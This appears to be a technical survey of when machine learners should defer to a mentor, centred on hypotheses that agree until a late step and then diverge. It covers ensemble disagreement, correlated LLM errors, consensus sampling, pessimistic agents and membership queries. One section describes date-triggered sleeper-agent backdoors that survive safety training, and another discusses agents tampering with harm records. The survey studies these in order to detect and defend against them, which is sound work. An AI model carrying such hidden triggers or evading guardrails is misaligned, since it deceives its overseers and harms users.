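Disagreement here is the variance that EnsembleDAgger uses as its doubt rule. The second formula does not include the common part $c$. Suppose that in one ensemble of ten networks, $c$ has a variance of 1 and $u$ has a variance of 0.01, while in another ensemble of ten, $c$ is always zero and $u$ has a variance of 1. The first ensemble shows a hundredth as much disagreement as the second, but the variance of its mean error is about ten times as large.

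More sophisticated statistics on the same scores would not help. If three judges all give an essay 8 points, the essay may deserve 8, or it may deserve 5 and all three judges may have overrated it by 3. The scores are the same either way. Afrin and Shihab prove that, in general, identifying a common error from the scores requires an outside measure of quality or some further assumption about the errors.

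A mentor's label is an outside measure of this kind, so labels can expose an error that all the networks already make, but not one that begins at $T$. A mentor can also make mistakes, and Afrin and Shihab show that random mistakes in the outside measure look exactly like an error shared by the whole ensemble. To fix this, they use two outside measures whose mistakes are independent.

An error the networks share does more damage when the learner searches for the option its ensemble rates highest, because the search tends to pick options that the networks overrate together. If $v$ is the variance of the networks' mean error, and errors are no more prone to extremes than a normal distribution, the expected overrating of the chosen option is at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$ for $K$ options. This bound is 2.1 standard deviations for 10 options and 3.7 for 1,000.

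There is some direct evidence that disagreement can be a weak guide to when to ask. Gleave and Irving (2022), cited by Afrin and Shihab, used ensembles of reward models (networks that predict human ratings of text) to choose which examples people should label. Choosing by disagreement did no better than choosing at random, and the estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to the actual error.

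### How often language models make the same mistake

Language models from different companies should be more varied than networks from a single training setup. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how varied they are in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they looked only at questions both got wrong, since two good models will agree on correct answers.

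On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42 percent, against 13 percent by chance. Pairs from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, as did pairs of more accurate models, even after allowing for those factors. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

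These figures overstate how often a disagreement trigger would fail, because they leave out questions that only one of the two models gets wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring how often both models give the same wrong answer, out of all cases in which at least one is wrong. For a learner that asks for help when two models disagree, this is the share of those cases in which it would not ask.

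For example, suppose two models each get 20 out of 100 questions wrong. They both miss 12 of the same questions, and they choose the same wrong option on 60 percent of those 12. At least one model is wrong on 28 questions, and the models agree on about 7 of these, or 26 percent. If the models erred independently and chose wrong options at random, they would agree on about 4 percent of the questions that at least one of them got wrong.

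For numerical predictions, Afrin and Shihab give a formula for how many independent networks an ensemble is worth. If the errors have equal variance and an average correlation of $\rho$, the number is

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{M}{1 + (M-1)\rho}.$$

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. By the formula, these three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1.3. The paper gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, which makes three people equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.5 independent ones.

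Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent.

A trigger may still work on questions where the majority vote fails, because the minority answers that a vote discards would cause the learner to ask for help. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on only 5. A learner that acted only when the 15 agreed would have acted on at most 100 questions and been right on at least 95 percent of them. But it would have asked for help on about two-thirds of the test, which is a lot of asking to be somewhat more reliable than the best model.

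One of the hardest questions, about a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling, resembles late divergence. Only one of the 15 models answered it correctly. Manrique and colleagues attribute the failures to the ruling being too recent for the models' training data. When a court changes the law, models that learned the old law can all become wrong at once, even though the models haven't changed.

Apart from such cases, these studies measure shared errors on present inputs, not late divergence. Two models with the same late-diverging rule would make no errors on a test given before $T$, so they would not add to the measured correlation. The studies do show that it is unsafe to treat models as independent draws, even when they come from different companies.

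Shared errors also matter when choosing a mentor. Kim and colleagues used one language model to grade others and found that it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. If an ensemble of language models defers to another language model, the mentor may confirm the error that the ensemble asked about.

### Networks whose behavior depends on the date

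Neural networks can learn a rule that changes on a date. The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. According to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), they trained language models to behave helpfully in evaluations and harmfully in other circumstances, such as when the prompt gave a particular year. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that this behavior could survive the usual safety training. In some cases, training on prompts designed to provoke bad behavior instead taught the models to recognize their cue more precisely.

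One likely reason is that training has nothing to correct on examples without the cue, as with any late-diverging hypothesis. These experiments show that networks can hold late-diverging rules. They provide much less evidence about how often such rules arise by accident, because the researchers put them there deliberately.

Later work has used cues other than a stated date. *ContextBench* (2025) includes a model that responds with abuse when a prompt mentions events after a certain time. The cues are news headlines from 2023.

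It is also unclear what a language model uses as the current year. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked models directly what year it was, and also gave them the beginning of a sentence, such as "In 2019 there", to see whether they continued with a past-tense verb. Stating a different year in the prompt changed the direct answer 94.6 percent of the time but the year implied by the verbs only 1.7 percent of the time.

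A tester who writes a future date into the prompt may therefore change the stated year but not the year implied by verb tense. A rule tied to the stated year could change a model's behavior on New Year's Day. In base models, the year implied by verb tense follows the training data, so a rule tied to it might change the model's behavior only when someone trains the model on newer text.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether disagreement within an ensemble would catch such a model at the moment its behavior changes. The nearest work is *Lie Detector* (2025), which looks for hidden cues by finding inconsistencies between two models that different companies trained independently. The method allows for both models being compromised, but if both reacted to the same date in the same way, comparing their outputs would reveal nothing. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models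 via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) instead compares a model's answers with a record of safe behavior, and reports 92.5 percent accuracy with no false alarms. Unlike an ensemble, that method needs a trusted record.

The result of the missing experiment would probably depend on where the rule came from. If one network in ten had learned to change on a certain date, a trigger based on the largest gap would react on that date. If the rule came from training data that all ten shared, they would probably all learn it and change together.

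### Training networks to disagree

A designer can also train the members of an ensemble to differ. DivDis, which Lee, Yao and Finn published in 2023 as *Diversify and Disambiguate*, trains several heads that all fit the labeled data but give different answers on a set of unlabeled inputs. The designer then uses a few new labels to choose which head to keep. D-BAT, from the same year, is similar. As *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) describes it, D-BAT rewards networks for agreeing on the training data and disagreeing on data of another kind, and its experiments suggest that this reduces reliance on shortcuts such as brightness.

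With this approach, a learner that asks for help no longer needs its ensemble to contain a correct member by luck, because any disagreement triggers a request. But the networks learn to disagree on the inputs that the designer supplies, so those inputs have to resemble the one at step $T$.

Some newer methods create inputs for the members of an ensemble to disagree on. In *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026) attached five heads to each shared network and trained them on satellite images. Heads that receive the same features and labels can end up giving nearly the same answers, so Anumasa and colleagues blurred about 30 percent of the training images and rewarded the heads for disagreeing on those. Three networks with five heads each then detected unfamiliar images from two other collections at least as well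 as five separate networks, with 38 percent fewer parameters.

Blurring is a sensible choice for images, since ordinary networks already disagree more about blurred ones. For the pricing program, the designer could copy the spring sales and change their dates to July. Networks trained to disagree on the copies would disagree on July 1, and the program would ask a cashier. But they would disagree just as much if the discount continued. Every new day is unfamiliar, so a program that had learned to doubt all future dates would have to ask again each day. To avoid this, the designer must know which changes should make the networks disagree. For the clinic, the designer would have to supply records that mention the specialist's retirement, which nobody had thought of.

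Kosoy suggested a way around this in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. For each prediction, the learner would train a second network to give the opposite answer, then compare the two networks by how quickly they trained or how large their weights became. This uses the present input, so at step $T$ the learner doesn't need to guess about the future. Some network can nearly always fit the past labels and still give the opposite answer, so the learner should ask for help only if the opposite answer was about as easy to learn. The learner would have to train a network for every decision.

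Other researchers estimate a model's error on new, unlabeled data by keeping the model fixed and training a second network, a "critic", to agree with it on the training data and disagree with it as much as possible on the new data. If even the critic disagrees little on the new data, the model's error there is probably small. But it is hard to train directly for the most disagreement, so these methods optimize a substitute. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* shows that for two existing substitutes, the critic that scores best need not be the one that disagrees most. A critic can therefore disagree little because its training failed to find the most disagreement possible.

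### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, start from a group of models and assume that some of them are safe, without knowing which. Their algorithm has $k$ models, a number $s$ that the operator believes to be safe, and a maximum number of rounds $R$. In each round it does the following:

1. It picks one of the $k$ models at random and draws an answer $y$ from it.
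2. It finds the probability that each model gives to $y$ and puts these in order, from the smallest, $p_{(1)}(y)$, to the largest, $p_{(k)}(y)$.
3. It returns $y$ with probability

$$\frac{\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_{(i)}(y)},$$

and otherwise goes on to the next round.

If $R$ rounds pass without an answer, the algorithm abstains, and a learner could then defer to its mentor. With $s = 1$ and a single round, this is the rule Cohen and colleagues apply to their top set.

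Kalai and colleagues prove that for any set of unsafe answers, the chance of returning one is at most $R$ times the average chance among the $s$ safest models. If those models each give an unsafe answer one time in a million and $R$ is 20, the chance is at most 20 in a million, whatever the other models do.

The guarantee covers late divergence if enough models are still safe at step $T$, and a minority can be enough. Suppose five models have always agreed, but at $T$ three of them assign probability 1 to a harmful action and the other two assign probability 1 to a safe one. With $s = 2$, the two smallest probabilities for the harmful action are both 0, so the algorithm never returns it. The same is true of the safe action, so the algorithm abstains.

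The operator has to choose $s$ correctly, though. With $s = 3$, the three smallest probabilities for the harmful action are 0, 0 and 1, so the algorithm returns that action with probability 1/3 in each round and has an 87 percent chance of returning it within five rounds. If all five models assigned the harmful action probability 1 at the same time, the algorithm would return it in the first round for any $s$ from 1 to 5.

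Kalai and colleagues point out that to defeat the algorithm with a hidden cue, an attacker would have to plant the same cue in more than $k - s$ models. This is a good defense if the models have independent origins, but a single cause could affect all of them if they learned from the same data. The models' record before $T$ also doesn't help us estimate $s$.

In one experiment, Kalai and colleagues used three sources of images, one of which secretly encoded a credit card number in each picture. Choosing a source at random would give an unsafe image a third of the time. Consensus sampling with $s = 2$ returned no unsafe images for 30 prompts. It abstained on 37 percent of the prompts with one round and on none with four. The test was easy because the unsafe source gave all its probability to its own image and so stood out.

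Abstaining can be a serious problem when answers are long. Two safe models seldom give similar probabilities to the same page of text, so the algorithm may reject nearly everything. Kalai and colleagues' bound on how often it abstains holds only when most of the models are safe and their answers overlap. For three models, two of them safe with an overlap of 0.2, the chance of abstaining after $R$ rounds is at most $0.9^R$, or about 12 percent after 20 rounds. The problem is smaller for a choice between two actions, where models that agree also overlap. The guarantee also applies to each prompt separately, so small risks can add up over many uses.

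*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) presents a successor that never abstains. If all the rounds fail, it returns one of the rejected answers, chosen partly by the probability each answer gets from the models that favor it most. Its safety proof assumes that fewer than half of the models are unsafe. Three late-diverging models out of five violate that assumption, and with $s = 2$ the method would usually return the harmful action where the original algorithm would have abstained.

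## Comparing long-run consequences instead of the next answer

The triggers described so far all compare the hypotheses' answers for the current input. Whether that is enough depends on whether the hypotheses describe what the mentor would do now or how the world will respond to the learner's actions.

A learner that imitates a mentor can safely compare its hypotheses about the mentor one step at a time. If all the hypotheses predict the same action and one of them is correct, the mentor would have taken that action too, so the learner loses nothing by not asking. If the action leads to ruin ten years later, it would have done so with the mentor in charge. The imitation learner of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda relies on this and never has to predict consequences, but it also repeats its mentor's mistakes.

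A learner that is meant to do better than its mentor needs hypotheses about the world. Each hypothesis, called a world model, takes the history and a proposed action and assigns a probability to each possible next observation and reward. Two world models can agree about the next observation but disagree about the action's long-run consequences. A learner that compares only their predictions for the next step may not discover this disagreement until after it has taken an irreversible action.

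### Twenty days with the wrong oil

Suppose a program runs an engine for 20 days. On the first morning it can fill the engine with a cheap oil or defer to a mentor, who would use an expensive one. Nobody can change the oil later. The engine earns 1 a day with the cheap oil and 0.75 with the expensive one. The program has two world models. Under model A, the cheap oil is harmless. Under model B, it slowly corrodes the engine, which runs normally for nine days, fails on the tenth at a cost of 100, and earns nothing more.

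Both models predict earnings of 1 for each of the first nine days, so the divergence step is day 10. A KWIK learner that predicts each day's earnings would predict correctly for nine days without asking for help, then output $\perp$ on the tenth. This satisfies the KWIK guarantee, since the learner never makes a wrong prediction. But if B is correct, the mentor's answer on day 10 can't save the engine, because the irreversible step was on day 1.

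The program can find the disagreement in time by adding up what each model predicts for all 20 days.

| | Under model A | Under model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap oil, plain total | 20 | −91 |
| Expensive oil, plain total | 15 | 15 |
| Cheap oil, discount factor 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Expensive oil, discount factor 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The models' plain totals already differ by 111 on the first morning. Whether the program defers depends on how it combines the models. If it gives B a weight of 1 percent and takes the average, it expects $0.99 \times 20 - 0.01 \times 91 = 18.89$ from the cheap oil, more than the 15 from deferring, so it goes ahead. It would defer only if B's weight were above about 4.5 percent, and nothing it observes before day 10 can raise B's weight relative to A's. A program that judges each option by its worst case compares −91 with 15 and defers.

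The last two rows show how discounting can undo this. Many agents multiply each reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ once for every step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the loss of 100 on day 10 counts as about 0.2. The cheap oil is then worth more than the expensive oil even under model B, so the worst-case program uses it too. In this example, it defers only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.56.

Some standard ways of scoring a learner also don't count losses like this one. Plaut and colleagues point out in their work on irreversible environments that many results compare the learner with a reference policy on the states the learner reaches. No policy can earn anything from a broken engine, so from day 11 on, the program that broke it scores as well as the best possible policy. To count the loss, we have to compare two histories, one with the learner in charge from the start and one with the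 mentor in charge.

### A pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe a reinforcement learner that plans for the worst case. It keeps one posterior over world models and another over models of the mentor. The value of following a policy $\pi$ from step $t$ in a world model $\nu$ is

$$V_\nu^\pi = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \geq t} \gamma^{k-t} r_k\right],$$

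where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the factor $1-\gamma$ keeps the value in the same range. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It takes world models in order of posterior weight until their combined weight exceeds a set fraction $\beta$.
2. For every policy, it finds the lowest value that any of these models gives. It picks the policy whose lowest value is highest, and that number is its pessimistic value.
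3. It draws one world model and one mentor model at random, according to their weights, and computes how much that mentor would earn in that world.
4. It defers if the mentor's value exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

Under this rule, the agent asks for help when the mentor might achieve more than the agent can count on achieving itself. Its behavior depends heavily on $\beta$. In the engine example, a $\beta$ of 0.95 would leave only model A in the comparison, because A has 99 percent of the weight, so even the pessimistic agent would use the cheap oil. To include B, $\beta$ must be at least 0.99.

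Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually becomes worth at least as much as the mentor's, while the probability of deferring falls to zero. They also prove a safety result. Let $E$ be any event that has not yet happened, such as the first use of a cheap oil. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time by its own action is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}.$$

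Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true world model $\mu$, and $c_E$ is the prior weight of one particular wrong model divided by $w(\mu)$.

The wrong model in the proof is a late-diverging hypothesis. It matches the true model exactly until $E$ happens, then predicts zero reward forever, so the odds between the two stay at $c_E$ until $E$ happens. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent keeps the wrong model in the comparison for as long as the true one has a reasonable weight. Any plan that begins by causing $E$ then has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or defers. Late-diverging hypotheses are dangerous elsewhere because they persist, but here their persistence protects the agent without requiring its designers to know which events are bad.

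Discounting does not weaken this protection, because the wrong model predicts zero reward from the moment $E$ happens. But the protection is useful only if $E$ is the right event. If $E$ is the engine's failure, the agent could use the cheap oil on day 1, hand over to the mentor on day 10 and still satisfy the theorem, because the theorem excludes steps that the mentor chooses. $E$ therefore has to be the act of filling the engine with cheap oil. The theorem covers this event too, as long as a program can recognize it with little enough computation.

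The required $\beta$ can be very close to 1. If the true model has a prior weight of 0.01 and $c_E$ is 0.001, a 99 percent guarantee requires the agent to compare models that cover 99.99999 percent of the posterior. Cohen and Hutter note that an initial period with the mentor in charge would help here too.

The proofs assume that the true world model and the mentor's policy belong to the agent's classes, and that true rewards never fall below some positive number. The class of world models must also contain the model that predicts zero reward after $E$. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every world model that runs within certain limits of time and memory. The performance results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to reach the mentor's level. The calculations are also intractable for any rich class.

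Unlike an imitator, the pessimistic agent can surpass its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however close $\beta$ is to 1, while an imitator would keep choosing heads half the time.

### Asking what the mentor might do

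Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses hypotheses about the mentor to avoid bad consequences. The setting allows traps, states from which the agent can never again get high reward. No algorithm can avoid every trap without help. If one of two untried actions leads to a trap, an algorithm that picks the safe action in one environment will pick the trap in another where the two actions are swapped.

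Each of Kosoy's hypotheses has two parts, a world model and a policy for the mentor. Kosoy assumes the mentor is "sane", meaning it never enters a trap and takes a best long-run action with probability greater than some small $\epsilon$. The agent begins with $N$ equally weighted hypotheses and divides time into blocks. For each block, it draws a hypothesis at random according to the weights and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the mentor some chance of taking that action, and delegates to the mentor if any does not. It also drops every hypothesis whose weight falls below a threshold $\eta$.

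The check looks only one step ahead, but it can prevent a disaster many steps away. In the engine example, a hypothesis that contains model B must also contain a mentor who never uses the cheap oil, because a sane mentor would not ruin the engine. A hypothesis that contains model A might have a mentor who uses it half the time. These hypotheses predict the same earnings for nine days, but they already disagree about the mentor on the first morning, so the agent delegates. Seeing the mentor use the cheap oil refutes B, while seeing the mentor use the expensive oil doubles the odds of B.

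The threshold $\eta$ can make the agent lose the correct hypothesis. Kosoy shows that the probability of this is at most $\eta(N-1)$, or about 1 percent for 100 hypotheses and $\eta = 0.0001$. But a lower threshold means more delegations. The expected information from each delegation is at least on the order of $\eta\epsilon$, and the agent has only $\ln N$ nats to learn, so it delegates at most on the order of $\ln N/(\eta\epsilon)$ times.

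The agent plans roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead. With suitable settings, the bound on regret falls in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, while the bound on the number of delegations grows in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. Planning 10,000 times further ahead thus makes the bound on regret ten times smaller and the bound on delegations ten times larger. The agent learns to act almost optimally even if the mentor only picks at random among safe actions.

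These bounds apply only when the numbers of hypotheses, states and actions are finite, and the designer must fix $\gamma$ in advance. Plaut and colleagues object that an agent with enough time can ask about every state if there are finitely many, whereas in the real world the same state never occurs twice.

### Bounding the probability of harm

A system can also leave the choice of actions to an ordinary agent and check each action before the agent takes it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, study a guardrail of this kind. Each hypothesis gives a probability of harm, written $H$, for a proposed action in its context $x_t$. The guardrail compares the same top set that the imitation learner uses, and rejects the action if any member gives harm a probability above a chosen limit. If the prior weight of the correct hypothesis is $w$ and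 $\alpha$ is less than $\delta w$, then with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the following holds at every step and for every action:

$$P(H \mid x_t, h^*) \leq \max_{h \in \text{top set}} P(H \mid x_t, h).$$

A second bound does not require finding the top set. It is the largest product of any hypothesis's posterior weight and the probability of harm under that hypothesis, divided by $\delta w$. Suppose $\delta$ and $w$ are both 1 percent, and a hypothesis with a posterior weight of 1 percent predicts certain harm. The bound is then at least 100, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. To keep the bound below 10 percent, every product would have to be below 1 in 100,000.

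A third result is that, after enough data, the hypothesis with the largest such product gives a probability of harm at least as high as the correct hypothesis does. The result assumes that all observations come independently from one fixed distribution, so it doesn't cover hypotheses that agree until a later time. It also doesn't specify how much data is enough.

The definition of harm determines how far ahead the guardrail checks. Bengio and colleagues allow the probability of harm to depend on anything in the hypothesis, but one of their examples uses only the next state. If harm means the engine fails the next day, models A and B both put the probability of harm from the cheap oil at zero on the first morning, and the guardrail allows it. If harm means the engine fails within 20 days, model B puts that probability at 1, and the guardrail rejects the oil as long as B is in the top set.

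Looking ahead matters even more when labels can become unreliable. Bengio and colleagues consider two hypotheses, one in which $H$ means that harm has occurred and one in which it means that harm has been recorded. The two agree while the records are accurate. If the recording system fails, the next label comes from the faulty record and favors the wrong hypothesis. Asking for a label when the hypotheses diverge is enough for a KWIK learner, but here the answer would be evidence against the correct hypothesis. The proposed solution is to keep both hypotheses in the top set and reject the first action that would tamper with the records. This works only if the correct hypothesis treats tampering as harmful and predicts it beforehand.

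Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated choice among ten actions, each with known features. There were 1,024 possibilities for which features increased the reward, and the correct one was unknown. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion and ended the episode, which otherwise lasted up to 25 steps. Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with $\alpha$ near 1 rejected few actions, and explosions were frequent. With $\alpha$ near 0, it rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With $\alpha$ between these extremes, it did about as well as a simpler guardrail that averaged the probability of harm over all hypotheses. Limiting the risk of each action can still leave a high total risk over many steps. If every action has a 10 percent chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 steps is 93 percent.

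### Predicting many answers together

Long-run consequences depend on how uncertain events are correlated. A learner can predict each answer separately, or it can make a joint prediction, which assigns a probability to every combination of answers.

Suppose that on June 30, the shop's pricing program gives equal weight to a permanent discount and one that ends that night. It separately predicts a 50 percent chance of a discount on July 1 and a 50 percent chance on July 2. Treating the two days as independent would give a 25 percent chance of a discount on July 1 but not on July 2, which neither hypothesis allows. The correct joint prediction is a 50 percent chance of a discount on both days and a 50 percent chance of a discount on neither, so a label for July 1 would also settle July 2.

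*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the same point with a drawing that a network labels "rabbit" or "duck" with equal probability. People may be divided about the drawing, or they may all agree and the network may not have learned their answer. Both cases give the same probabilities for one person's answer. For two people's answers, the first case gives each of the four combinations a probability of 25 percent, while the second allows only combinations in which both people give the same answer. The paper proves that a learner can predict each answer very accurately on its own and still, in some problems, decide no better than by guessing. Accurate joint predictions are enough for nearly optimal decisions.

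Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021) show in *From Predictions to Decisions* that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the joint prediction differs from the ideal one by $d$ nats of KL divergence, the decision loses at most $\sqrt{2d}$ in expected reward. A $d$ of 0.005 or less therefore keeps the loss to at most 0.1. In one of their examples, a learner chooses among slot machines. All but one pay out at random half the time, and the last either always pays or never does. Before the first try, every machine has a 50 percent chance of paying as far as the learner knows, so a learner with only separate predictions can't tell that the last machine is special. With 100 machines, it would need on the order of 100 tries to find the best policy. A learner with joint predictions would try the last machine first and know the best policy after that one try.

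Researchers disagree about how much joint scores add in practice. Wen and colleagues quote a 2021 paper by Wang and colleagues, which found that scores for separate predictions almost entirely determine joint scores. But *The Neural Testbed* (2021), a benchmark of randomly generated problems, showed a clear difference between methods when it scored ten predictions together.

Joint predictions need not take much computation. Osband and colleagues add a small network, the epinet, to an existing one. The epinet takes a random number as an extra input, and the more the output varies with that number, the more the network could still learn from further data. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, this produced better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters than two of those networks. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization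 of Molecular Designs* (2025) applies the approach to designing molecules and reports that training reduces this variation only near the training data, and that adding fixed, untrained networks greatly improves the joint predictions. Such a system's uncertainty about July would therefore depend partly on networks that were not trained on the spring sales.

Taylor and colleagues suggest replacing the list of hypotheses with one joint distribution over the answers to all possible questions. They hope for guarantees that need only a "grain of truth", meaning that the distribution is a mixture of a good one and some others. If the good distribution makes up 1 percent of the mixture, the mixture gives any set of answers at least 1 percent of the probability that the good one gives it. The mixture's total log loss, a standard measure of prediction error, is then at most $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats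 higher than the good distribution's, however many questions there are. But with late divergence, all of this extra loss can come from one question, because giving the correct answer for July 1 a probability of 1 percent adds $\ln 100$ nats. They also point out that computing with the full joint distribution would be intractable.

### When some model always predicts disaster

A rich class of models nearly always contains one that fits the data and predicts disaster, which gives an agent that looks far ahead a reason to ask for help. Like the imitation learner, the agent has to ignore some models or keep asking for help forever.

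The prior determines how long an agent keeps avoiding a safe action. Suppose a machine has a harmless setting, and the agent's model class contains a model in which the setting ruins the machine on its first use, another in which it does so on its second use, and so on. The true model has a prior weight of 1 percent, and the others share the rest. An agent with a $\beta$ of 0.99 will not use the setting on its own until the true model has more than 99 percent of the posterior. If each of the other models has half the weight of the one before, this takes 14 safe uses by the mentor. If the weight of the $n$th model is proportional to $1/(n(n+1))$, which falls much more slowly, it takes about 9,800. Cohen and Hutter's proof that deferring becomes rare covers both cases because it holds only in the limit.

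Discounting lets the agent stop sooner by making distant disasters count for less, but some of those disasters may be real. If the engine could run indefinitely, a worst-case program would use the cheap oil whenever the failure came after 36 or more good days with a $\gamma$ of 0.9, or 207 or more with a $\gamma$ of 0.99. A longer horizon protects against slower disasters, but it also means more models can count against an action.

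Excessive caution has also been a problem in practice. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett (2003) in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, because some simple hypotheses may predict harm from harmless actions no matter how much data the system has. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior might help.

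### Many small risks

Better planning cannot remove the need to ask in every case. Plaut and colleagues prove this in their model of avoiding catastrophe, where an action's payoff is its chance of avoiding one. Let $\mu_t(x_t, y)$ be the payoff of action $y$ at step $t$, $y_t$ the learner's action and $m(x_t)$ the mentor's. For any algorithm whose requests become an ever smaller share of the steps, the worst-case regret approaches 1:

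$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \sup_{\mu,\, m} \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{t=1}^{n} \mu_t(x_t, m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{n} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)\right] = 1.$$

A regret of 1 means the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the learner is certain to cause it. In the worst case, the learner's regret approaches 1 as the number of steps grows.

The proof uses a problem with many small, unrelated risks. Each input is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. Plaut and colleagues divide the range of inputs into equal sections. In each section, one action is safe and the other carries a slight risk, which is zero at the section's edges and greatest in the middle. The safe action varies independently between sections, so a label in one section gives no information about the others.

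For example, suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 requests, and the risk rises at a slope of 1. No single mistake has more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. But at least 9,000 sections never get a label, so the learner can only guess in them. It makes about 450,000 mistakes with an average risk of 1 in 40,000, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000. A mentor who knows the safe action in every section runs no risk.

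In the proof, the number of sections grows faster than the number of requests but more slowly than the number of steps. If there were too few sections, the learner could ask once in each and never make a mistake. If there were as many sections as steps, each mistake would do so little harm that a learner that was wrong every time would still have at least a 61 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe.

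This argument depends on the class of possible mentors being too rich, not on hypotheses diverging late. The learner can know every input in advance, and hypotheses about an unlabeled section disagree as soon as an input falls in it. But as the number of sections grows, the class includes every pattern of safe actions across them, so its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which a class can produce every pattern of answers, is infinite. The theorem does not apply to Plaut and colleagues' algorithm for classes that are learnable in the ordinary sense, because that requirement excludes such unlimited variety.

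## What other triggers and queries can detect

The shop's pricing program could avoid its July problem by asking a cashier in June what members will pay in July. None of the triggers described so far would make it ask, because they all respond only to inputs that have already arrived. Even a learner that compares long-run consequences asks only about its current action. Other methods ask about inputs that haven't arrived, react to unfamiliar inputs, give changeable hypotheses less weight from the start, or examine how a network produces its answers. Only some of these methods can detect a late-diverging hypothesis before the divergence step $T$.

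### Asking about the future in advance

Learning theorists use the term membership query for a question about an input that the learner made up. To find a useful one, the learner searches all the inputs it can construct for the one on which its hypotheses disagree most:

$$x' = \arg\max_{x} D\big(\{h(x) : h \in C_t\}\big).$$

It then asks the mentor to label $x'$ immediately. The ordinary triggers use the same measure of disagreement, but here $x$ can be any input, not just the present one.

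If the switch comes in 2030, the emeralds that a learner sees in 2026 can't change the odds between "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But the learner can ask in 2026 what color an emerald first examined in 2031 would be. The first hypothesis gives "green" a probability of 1 and the second gives it 0, so a correct answer of "green" eliminates the second hypothesis four years before the switch.

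One question can also remove many hypotheses at once. If 999 versions of "grue" switch to blue on successive days, a learner that waits for emeralds to arrive has to ask 999 times. But by the day after the last switch, all 999 versions predict blue, so a single question about that day removes them all. The shop's discount might end on any of the next 365 days or not at all. The program can find the right one of these 366 hypotheses in at most nine questions by asking each time about a date in the middle of the remaining range. If it waited, it would have to ask every day until the discount ended. This advantage disappears if each wrong hypothesis errs on only one day, because each question then removes only one hypothesis.

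The method also works for conditions other than dates. A medical system might have two hypotheses about its goal, one that it should reduce cancer cases and another that it should give people more healthy years. Removing a tumor fits both hypotheses, but killing everyone fits only the first, because it would end cancer. A person can answer whether the system should do that without any patient being at risk.

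*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) applies this idea to reinforcement learning. The system builds a model that generates imaginary sequences of events, searches for informative sequences of several kinds, and asks a user to rate each step. It learns a reward function from these ratings and uses it to train an agent. The agent may later start from situations absent from training, but the method assumes that the world still responds to actions as it did before. A machine that began to respond differently at step $T$ would violate this assumption.

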